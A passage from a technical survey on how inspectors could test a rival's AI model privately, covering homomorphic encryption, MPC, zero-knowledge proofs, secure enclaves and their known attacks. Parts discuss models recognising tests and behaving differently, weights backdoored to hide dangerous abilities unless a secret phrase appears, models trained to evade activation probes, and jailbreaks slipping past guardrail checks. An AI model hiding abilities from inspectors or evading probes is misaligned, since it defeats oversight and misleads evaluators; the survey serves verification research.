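*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It aims to let a company that runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts block attempts to bypass the model's safety training without reading the prompts. One check takes the encrypted 4,096-entry activation vector of the prompt's last token after layer 32. It subtracts the average vector for harmless prompts and measures how closely the difference points in a "toxic" direction. It then does the same with the average for harmful prompts and a "jailbreak" direction. If both results exceed their thresholds, the system returns a refusal instead of the model's answer, but the company does not see whether this happened.

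This check used about 5 gigabytes of extra graphics memory. It caused no delay because it ran on a second processor while the model was still generating its 200-token answer. Another check, which computes gradients under encryption, needed about 110 gigabytes.

The encrypted checks made the same decision as the ordinary versions on 99.7% of all prompts. But the checks were poor at stopping attacks. On average, 11.0% of attacks succeeded without any check, 11.0% with the activation check and 10.8% with the gradient check. The activation check blocked 23% of the attack prompts, but apparently only ones that would have failed anyway.

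In Min and colleagues' system, the directions belong to the company, which stores them unencrypted. Keeping an inspector's directions secret would require multiplying two ciphertexts, as in the worked example. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) implements that step for a small classifier, which several organisations train jointly without anyone seeing its weights. The classifier works on encrypted vectors of 768 numbers, but those vectors come from a public model that the user runs in ordinary software.

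Work on smaller models includes the gradient-based measure by Xu and colleagues described earlier. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also cites an MPC method that explains why a model made one decision rather than another (a contrastive explanation) while keeping the model confidential.

An inspector would also have to find a useful direction in a model whose activations it cannot see, a problem these systems avoid. Min and colleagues' directions come from sample prompts that the company runs through its own model without encryption. A direction from another model would not work, because the same entry in the activations can mean something different in each model.

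The parties could also compute the direction under encryption. The inspector would send two kinds of encrypted prompts, such as honest and deceptive statements, and the owner's machine would subtract one group's average activation vector from the other's. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). At Park and colleagues' March speed of 15 seconds per prompt, 200 sample prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model would take 50 minutes. Computing the direction this way also makes abuse harder, because the inspector can no longer choose one that reads out a particular entry.

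### How can the owner limit questions it cannot read?

Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspection usually takes place under a legal safe harbour, which protects the inspector as long as it stays within agreed bounds. The owner may want proof during the test that the inspector is staying within those bounds. Tools that detect attempts to copy a model, such as PRADA and SEAT, need readable queries, and Carlini and colleagues add that such tools are often easy to evade even when the queries are readable.

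The owner could also check for copying afterwards. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* describes methods that test whether a suspect model was derived from another. The owner would need access to the suspect model, which a rival state could keep secret, and the copy would already exist by then.

The inspector could instead commit to its probes before the inspection and reveal some or all of them later. As in TRUCE, the protocol would also have to check that the probes it receives match the commitments. If 20 of 1,000 probes break the rules and the inspector must reveal 100 chosen at random, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 is among them. With only five forbidden probes, the chance rises to 59%. Revealing every probe would expose any violation, but the owner could then train on the questions, and an inspector could never reveal probes that contain classified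 knowledge. This remedy suits ordinary benchmarks that the inspector plans to retire.

Checking the rules inside the computation avoids revealing the probes. Min and colleagues' system computes an encrypted value g, which is 1 if a prompt is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and returns

g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal + noise.

The system adds random noise because g is only approximately 0 or 1. If g is 0.01 for a blocked prompt, a trace of the forbidden answer remains in the result, and anyone who decrypts the result can read that trace. The noise is therefore larger than the trace when the system blocks a prompt and close to zero when it does not.

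An owner could use the same method to confine an inspector to an agreed subject, but it is hard to write a rule that recognises the subject. Min and colleagues' best check was Llama Guard, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, and it let through 98.5% of attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. An inspector could use similar tricks to disguise a forbidden question. The owner could also write the rule to block embarrassing questions, so both sides would have to agree on it and test it beforehand. Rules for linear probes are much simpler, because the protocol can restrict the probes to certain layers and a fixed number of directions.

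A cap on the number of probes works without anyone having to judge their content. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that private inference systems enforce such caps for each user, and Kanpak and colleagues give each user a fixed allowance. The cap should cover the total number of bits released and apply jointly to inspectors who might pool their results.

Owners can also add noise to what they release. *Fusion* (2022) builds the noise into the model before the service starts, which makes copying harder even if the owner never sees a query. This is unsuitable for an inspection, because the inspector would be testing an altered model. Adding noise to the final score does much less harm. A model that gets 70% of questions right on average will score between about 670 and 730 on most tests of 1,000 questions, depending on which questions the inspector picks. Random noise of about five questions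 hardly widens that range.

Noise protects the owner only if the inspector cannot repeat the test, because averaging 100 runs reduces the noise tenfold. Kanpak and colleagues had the same problem with the noise that protects their decryption key. They calculated that an attacker could average it away by having the same query decrypted about 500,000 times, so they require the system to reject duplicate queries.

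Releasing only totals protects the owner most firmly, and it is the remedy that rival states could most easily accept. The owner does not need to know what the inspector asked, because a total out of 1,000 contains only 10 bits and no text to train on. As with Bricman's hashed answers, the inspector could still learn individual results by changing one item at a time, so the parties would have to limit how many tests overlap. The same approach works for activations, where the protocol could count how many of 1,000 prompts exceeded a probe's threshold and release only that number.

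This protection also hides the model's answers from the inspector. A low total may mean that the model lacks a skill, refused to answer, or answered correctly in an unexpected format. The parties could release separate totals for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, which would still amount to only about 20 bits. But the inspector could not read an answer marked wrong to check whether its answer key was mistaken, so it would have to test its questions thoroughly on other models first.

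## How does the inspector know that the right model answered honestly?

Encryption stops the owner from reading the prompts, but it doesn't force the owner to process them correctly. In the earlier homomorphic encryption example, the owner multiplied an encrypted 4 by its weight of 3 and returned (3702, 2710), which decrypts to about 12. If the owner adds 100 to the second number, the inspector decrypts 13 and sees nothing wrong. In a pass-or-fail test, the owner could skip the model, encrypt "pass" with the inspector's public key and send that back. MPC has the same weakness. In the Beaver triple example, the owner could change the result from 35 to 36 by adding 1 to its share of the product.

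The owner can also run a different model. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *zkGPT* that companies may secretly serve smaller models to save money. An owner under inspection has a stronger motive, because a model that knows less about weapons is more likely to pass. The owner can switch models without reading the prompts. Most published systems assume that this won't happen, because they treat the parties as semi-honest.

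### Committing to the weights

The first remedy is a commitment. The owner combines the model's weights with a random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The owner cannot later find other weights that produce the same hash. The random number prevents others from guessing the weights and checking them against the hash, which matters if the model is a public one with a small secret change.

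Owners usually commit with a tree of hashes, so that they can prove something about a few weights without processing all of them. The owner splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the owner supplies one neighbouring hash per level. With 7 billion weights in blocks of 1,000, the tree has 23 levels, so this evidence is 736 bytes.

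A commitment lets an inspector check that tests in January and June concern the same model, or that two inspectors received the same one. But the owner can commit to one model and answer with another, so the owner also has to prove that the committed weights produced the answers.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work for neural networks. The owner writes the model's computation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows weights and activations that satisfy all of them.

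Most of the equations come from matrix multiplications, which are large sums. A method called sumcheck lets the inspector check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the owner has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9 and claims that their sum is 24, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + 4x + 2y gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The owner adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + 8x. The inspector checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 16, add up to 24.
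2. The inspector picks a random x, say 10, for which 8 + 8x is 88. The owner sends f(10, y) = 43 + 2y, and the inspector checks that 43 + 45 = 88.
3. The inspector picks a random y, say 20, for which 43 + 2y is 83. The owner uses its commitment to prove that f(10, 20) is indeed 83.

If the owner claimed a sum of 25, it would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 8 + 9x. Two different lines cross at most once, so the true and false lines differ at a random x in at least 100 of 101 cases, which leaves the owner with another false claim to defend. Real systems use a much larger modulus, which makes successful cheating practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum over 17 million weights takes 24 rounds. A zero-knowledge version also masks the lines with random numbers, because 8 + 8x reveals something about the hidden values.

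For functions such as GELU, the parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the owner proves that every pair it used is in the table. The owner can also replace the inspector's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later, including other governments.

Some proof systems need public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used parameters that over 75 participants had created together. These are secure if at least one participant was honest. Two rival states could both help create such parameters, and each would then need to trust only itself.

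### Audits built on proofs

In ZkAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the owner commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor then sends any function it wants to evaluate. The owner runs the function on the data and weights and returns the result with a proof.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small recommender system and on MobileNet, an image classifier with a few million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and 5.5 minutes, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. An audit for copyrighted material in 1,020 training images cost $108. Checking whether the recommender had suppressed an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59. However, the owner reads the audit function before running it, and the auditor learns the model's architecture.

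*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a model's results on a public benchmark. Each answer comes with a short proof that contains a hash of the weights. The owner can also combine the proofs and reveal only the overall accuracy. The largest language model tested had 250,000 parameters. One proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, and every output token requires its own proof.

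The owner can run the whole test at normal speed, store the inputs and outputs, and prove the answers afterwards on many machines at once. South and colleagues also suggest that users challenge the owner to prove selected answers. If the owner used the wrong model for a tenth of its answers, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

### How fast are proofs now?

Proofs have become much faster since 2024. Xia and colleagues collected results for several systems, including zkLLM, DeepProve and one from the company Attestable. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100.

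| System | Model | Parameters | Processor | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | – | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | 13B model | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | 0.68 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | CPU server | 0.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 1 H100 | 0.019 seconds |
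| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1 H100 | 0.009 seconds |

The zkLLM time is an average over a 2,048-token prompt, and the conditions of the other tests also differ. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Even so, the change is large. Earlier in 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still described the overhead of full proofs as prohibitive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. At 110 tokens per second, proving 1,000 300-token answers to 128-token prompts would take a little over an hour on one processor.

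Attestable's system has limits that would matter to an inspector. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it handles up to 16,000 tokens and rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to integers, so it proves the answers of a slightly altered model. The company has also not named its proof system, and a rival state would have no reason to accept a proof whose method it cannot examine.

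These systems protect the weights and catch a dishonest owner, but none of them hides the inspector's prompts from the owner, who needs to know every intermediate value to write the proof.

### Adding proofs to homomorphic encryption

An owner that computes on encrypted prompts cannot read the activations, but it knows all the ciphertexts it handles, so it can prove that it applied the committed weights to the encrypted prompt in the agreed way. The proof must also show that the noise the owner adds for circuit privacy stays within a set range, because the owner could otherwise disguise a change to the answer as noise.

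The inspector should check the proof before it decrypts anything. This also blocks the attack in which an owner returns a damaged ciphertext and learns something from the inspector's reaction.

Such a proof would be slow because it covers the arithmetic on ciphertexts, which is far more work than running the model. As a rough estimate, if proving takes 80 times as long as the computation, as with FlashProve, the 15 seconds that Park and colleagues' system needs to read a prompt would become 20 minutes, and the one second for each output token would become 80 seconds. The true ratio could be lower, because homomorphic encryption already uses the exact whole-number arithmetic that proofs require. But memory could run out first. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and that the proof fitted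 on one processor only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Because the owner cannot read the prompts, the inspector can check the model with less computation by mixing in questions whose answers it has already collected from the owner's public service. If the owner uses a weaker model for a tenth of the prompts and 50 of the prompts are such checks, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of the 50 goes to the weaker model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents two protocols that also use private inference to check the provider's work and add a few extra tokens of computation.

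These checks work only if the substitute answers the check questions differently from the deployed model. A copy of the deployed model with only some virology knowledge removed would pass every check on history or programming. The inspector would need check questions close to the dangerous subject, but the public version may refuse to answer them.

A dishonest computation can also harm the model's owner. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, found that when an outside server works on data encrypted under both parties' keys, it can collude with the client to obtain the model without the owner noticing. They propose that the owner check the server's work before helping to decrypt the result. Two states using a neutral data centre would need a similar safeguard.

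### Catching a cheat in MPC

Maliciously secure MPC detects changes to shared numbers by attaching a secret tag to each one. Suppose the parties hold shares of a secret key, 20, which neither knows. Each number's tag is the number times 20, so a weight of 7 has the tag 140, or 39 modulo 101. The parties hold the tag in shares too.

If the owner adds 1 to its share of the weight, the weight becomes 8, whose tag should be 160, which is 59 modulo 101. The owner would have to add 20 to its share of the tag but doesn't know the key, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. When a check fails, the honest party stops before the protocol reveals the result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1 and three tags per number, which makes a successful guess practically impossible.

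The tags go through the same additions and multiplications as the numbers, so three tags roughly quadruple that part of the work. Xue and colleagues compare semi-honest and malicious security for function secret sharing, either with an outside dealer or with a trusted chip at each party's site that replaces the dealer. The table shows what one pass over 128 tokens takes, including the time to deliver the dealer's keys. The local network carries 1 gigabyte per second, and the long-distance one carries 70 megabytes per second with a 70-millisecond round trip.

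| Arrangement | Cost | BERT-Base, semi-honest | BERT-Base, malicious | Llama 2 7B, semi-honest | Llama 2 7B, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Offline data | 17 GB | 38 GB | 256 GB | 563 GB |
| | Time, local | 19 seconds | 44 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| | Time, long-distance | 4.9 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 62 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Trusted chips | Time, local | 1.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 18 seconds | 63 seconds |
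| | Time, long-distance | 46 seconds | 90 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Malicious security therefore takes about two to three and a half times as long in these arrangements. The figures for malicious security come largely from a performance model, which assumes that the dealer's material grows 2.2-fold. The increase can be larger in other arrangements, and was about sevenfold in Pentyala and colleagues' two-server audit of an image model.

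Like Peng and colleagues' paired chips, these trusted chips protect neither side if anyone extracts either chip's secrets. They also have direct access to the prompts and weights. Xue and colleagues do not model a version without a dealer or trusted chip, but they expect its preparation to take far more work than the inspection.

### Tying the computation to the commitment

Malicious security makes the owner compute correctly on the weights it enters, but does not stop it from entering the wrong ones. Xue and colleagues state that their protocol allows this substitution unless an additional component compares the model with a commitment.

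The protocol can recompute the hash of the weights for comparison, but hashing consists mostly of steps that MPC handles inefficiently. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that this approach took more than 30 hours over a long-distance network for a single prediction by a model with 3.9 million parameters.

Arc uses the model's weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Weights of 7, 2 and 5 become 7B + 2B² + 5B³, and the owner commits to this polynomial in advance. During the audit, the parties pick a random B, say 3, and compute the polynomial's value from the secret shares. Each party can do this on its own shares because the powers of B are public. The result is 174, or 73 modulo 101. The owner then has to prove that the committed polynomial also equals 73 at that point. If the owner had entered a weight of 8 instead of 7 in the audit, the shares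 would give 76 and the proof would fail. Arc adds a secret random number to the value so that the result reveals nothing about the weights.

Arc ran models of up to 85 million parameters, the largest of which was a version of BERT. Checking the inputs and committing to the outputs added between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction. The servers can keep the checked shares of the model, so they would not have to repeat the whole check for every question. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the first check of a model with 7 billion parameters would take several hours.

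The owner does not see the inspector's prompt, which enters the computation in secret shares, but all parties learn which audit function the inspector has chosen. The tests used three servers and assumed that at most one was dishonest. Rival states running the protocol between themselves would need a slower version.

Arc also identifies the party that breaks off an audit. Without this feature, an owner could stop every audit it was about to fail and blame a technical fault. In an inspection with only two parties, the inspector would know the owner was responsible but might be unable to convince anyone else.

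### Is the committed model the one that matters?

An owner can commit to a weak model, prove that it produced every answer, and keep a stronger model elsewhere. Proofs about the weak model's weights cannot show that the owner has no other model.

The inspector can at least link the tested model to a public service. It can pose as an ordinary customer, collect some answers and use South and colleagues' challenges to demand proof that the committed weights produced them. Arc gives each customer a 720-byte receipt that binds the answer to the committed model and that an auditor can use long afterwards. FlashProve could attach a proof to every reply. These methods don't help with a model that only a company's staff or an army uses, because the inspector has no independent access to its answers.

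A version without safeguards creates another difficulty because its weights, and therefore its commitment, differ from those of the deployed model. The owner could prove that it made the deployed model by further training the tested one. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about one and a half to three days. Full safety training changes many more weights and would take longer to prove.

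The commitment also needs to cover more than the weights. A company may add hidden instructions, search tools or extra reasoning time to its service, any of which can make the same weights more capable.

An owner can hide abilities in the model it commits to. It could train the model to answer weapons questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The inspector would test the exact weights that are deployed, receive a valid proof for every answer, and still get a misleading result.

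### Can the model recognise a test?

MPC and homomorphic encryption hide the prompt from the owner, but the model still computes the same function of the text as it would without encryption. If a model behaves differently when a question looks like a test, it will do so under encryption too. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

The owner doesn't have to intend this. A model that has seen many published benchmarks in training may have learned what they look like. It could recognize a test from multiple-choice options, unusually tidy questions or a simulated company network with no real employees.

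Private inspection can add more clues, such as the padding that hides a prompt's length and the special tokens in Park and colleagues' system. The parties could reduce these differences by using the same format in the deployed service.

Secrecy still makes it harder for the owner to train the model to recognise a particular test. The inspector can base its questions on real user requests and compare the answers with those the model gives ordinary customers. It could also use a hidden probe to check the model's activations for signs that the model has recognised a test. But the inspector would first have to find a direction in the activations that reliably indicates recognition, and an owner that expected such a probe could train the model to evade it.

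## Do secure enclaves give the same privacy more cheaply?

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's own operator should be unable to read. A model runs inside it at nearly its ordinary speed, because the chip encrypts the data it stores outside itself but computes on unencrypted data. The parties avoid the slow steps of MPC and FHE, but they have to trust the chip.

### How an enclave replaces the protocol

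Trask and colleagues describe how such a chip can keep two parties' secrets. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who reads the memory directly sees only ciphertext.

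The parties also need to know which program is running. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before loading it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the hashes and a random number the user has just supplied. The random number shows that the report is fresh. So that the parties can check the hashes, the developers publish their source code and ensure that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. Each party can then compile the program itself and compare hashes. The parties can't check the chip's own firmware this way because it is secret, so they have to trust it.

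*AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to AMD's enclave technology published in August 2026, notes that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. A program that sent every prompt to the owner would still pass attestation, so both parties have to approve the program before they send it any secrets. Trask and colleagues describe two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. The millionaires start an enclave with an open-source program that accepts their bank balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down.

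Parts of the inspection program may be secret, such as the owner's software for running the model or the inspector's scoring method. Trask and colleagues let each side hide these parts if a tool confirms that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list. The list contains operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. This stops the hidden code from leaking the inspector's prompts, but it does not guarantee honest answers, because an owner could build a weaker model entirely from permitted additions and multiplications.

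### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside inspectors had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model in this way. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and there were two tests:

- AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
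- Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 processor and an Intel host whose memory encryption is called TDX. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

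1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party requests the attestation and checks it.
3. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they first exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with any redactions.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
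6. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its staff grade them. The agreed result was therefore the full text of the answers, which an inspector could in principle use to train another model. The same enclave could have graded the answers and released only a score.

Trask and colleagues put the overhead of secure enclaves at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in their pilot. Even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would be far smaller than that of MPC and FHE, which have taken hundreds to thousands of times as long as ordinary software. They found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

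The pilot followed a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that both the model and the data were public. The trial showed which security features were still missing, but neither side had secret information at risk.

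Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the Gemini pilot's protection. First, Gemini relies on some proprietary code that Google could not replace with open-source functions in the time available, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Second, Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact files because building them requires Google's private signing keys. Third, a Google service verified the attestation and signed the result.

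Google also owned the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave, and that most users can assume the two won't collude. But in the pilot, the prompts had to be hidden from the cloud provider itself. AVERI was still much better protected than if it had sent its prompts through Google's ordinary interface, but it depended on Google's good faith at several points.

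The pilot's model fit on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 25 such processors with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

### What the parties have to trust

The methods differ mainly in what would have to go wrong for a secret to escape.

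| Method | The probes stay secret if | The weights stay secret if |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the owner's premises | the chip maker is honest and the owner cannot break the chip | the approved code releases only the agreed result |
| MPC with a dealer | the dealer does not collude with the owner | the dealer does not collude with the inspector |
| MPC between two parties alone | the underlying encryption holds and the protocol withstands a cheating owner | the underlying encryption holds and the protocol withstands a cheating inspector |
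| FHE on the owner's premises | ring-LWE remains hard to solve | the owner adds circuit privacy correctly |

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), users rely on AMD, the chip maker, to have put no backdoor in the silicon, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They also rely on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically.

In return, enclaves make it easier to show that the owner ran the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in an enclave during both testing and deployment and checking that the code and weights are the same. With MPC or FHE, the owner would have to supply a separate proof. An enclave can also easily handle tasks that are very slow under encryption, such as long agent runs or having a second model grade essays.

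### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves. Both require physical access to the machine. The hardware for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the weakness behind both attacks would require changes to the processor, and that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected.

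Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. SecurityWeek reported that both companies consider attacks requiring physical access to be outside their products' threat model, and Intel repeated this in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD has nevertheless begun to add defences. Its current firmware checks for one class of memory attack at start-up and includes the result in the attestation.

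De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that brief physical access is enough to undermine enclaves on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel's TDX, the technology used by the Gemini pilot's host, they also forged attestations, so that a machine running a malicious program appeared to be running the approved one. An owner could do this without the chip maker's help. The paper lists dishonest data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways for an attacker to gain access.

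Guards would not stop every attack. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves. It lets a malicious operator read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestations.

The connection between the user and the enclave is another weakness. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes this to the attestation protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where it is running. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Trask and colleagues also tie the two together, so their design would need checking against this result.

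### Whose building, and whose chip?

Most of the risk falls on the party that does not host the enclave. If the model's owner hosts it, the weights stay on the owner's premises, and a break in the chip's security exposes only the inspector's probes. If the inspector hosts it, the same break exposes the weights. A rival state would almost certainly refuse to send its best model abroad in a commercial server, so the inspector would have to send its classified probes to that state. The guards who make a data centre safer for ordinary customers would then work for the state the inspector fears, which could also take the machine to a laboratory and study it for as long as it liked.

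The choice of chip is just as awkward, because China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a processor made by the other. Scher and Thiergart, in their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that security features built into AI chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they also list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges.

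States cannot settle the matter by examining the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that techniques for checking an advanced chip's entire structure may exist but would destroy the chip. Destroying a few samples would provide little evidence about the chip that the parties actually use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from the same year which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

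Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya's MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya recommends that the field largely stop trying to build AI processors that two rival states can both trust.

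### A chip designed for distrust

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it or enforce agreed rules. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key. The design would be open source, and all parties would monitor its manufacture. Petrie and colleagues list mutually private evaluations among its uses.

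No such device exists yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a more cautious estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four to deploy them widely. It also notes that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

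Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident afterwards, much as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because perfect protection against a state is unrealistic. This standard works well for checking how many chips a country has, since inspectors who find a broken seal know to count again. It is much weaker for keeping secrets, because if an inspector finds a broken seal on the machine that held its classified questions, the machine's owner may already have read them.

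### A jointly guarded facility

Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart all consider a computing facility that both sides help to secure. Their main schemes use cryptography for commitments but do not rely on MPC or FHE to keep the data secret during the computation.

Harack and colleagues set out the most complete version. Hardware in the state's own data centres produces commitments to the data and programs it uses. The state later takes the underlying data to a neutral data centre, where the commitments prove that it is the same data. The other state brings its secret tests, the facility runs them, and only the results leave. The commitments can come from the enclave features of existing AI chips or from new devices attached to the network. They suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not undermine the other. They think states could verify compliance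 with rules for AI data centres this way within a few years, with a serious effort.

Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, and they list building such clusters as an open task. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they stress that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

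The facility for an inspection could be quite small. Four machines with eight H100s each have 2,560 gigabytes of graphics memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model and some working data. Guarding four machines in one room is much easier than guarding a data centre with 100,000 processors. But the weights would have to leave the owner's premises unless the room was located there. Even with guards, the parties would still have to decide which manufacturer's chips to use.

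### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya's design avoids that question by having each side bring its own computer. Both computers sit in an air-gapped environment, which connects to the outside only through controlled links. They run the same computation on the same data, and nothing leaves the environment unless their results match.

Suppose the agreed result is a score out of 1,000 and the correct score is 712. If the inspector's computer reported 713 to leak part of the weights, the owner's computer would detect the mismatch and block the release. The owner could not report a false score either, because the inspector's computer would block it.

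Both sides must also be able to see everything that leaves. They use optical splitters, in which two glass fibres are fused so that light from one enters both. A splitter contains no electronics, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. One splitter gives the owner an exact copy of whatever the inspector's computer sends. The owner's equipment converts the message to electricity and sends it out again at a different moment, to remove signals hidden in the timing or shape of the light. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the owner forwarded the message unchanged.

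Some small leaks remain, because the inspector's computer can deliberately return a wrong result, and the inspector then learns one bit from whether the release fails. The parties would therefore agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate. A few leaked bits are harmless when the secret is a model's billions of weights, but one bit could reveal the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question.

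Computers running the same model correctly may also give different results because of rounding. If a chip keeps four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001. Two chips that add numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different next-token scores, which can lead to different tokens and different answers. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit numbers so that different Nvidia processors give identical results. An American and a Chinese processor would also need a fixed order and number format to match.

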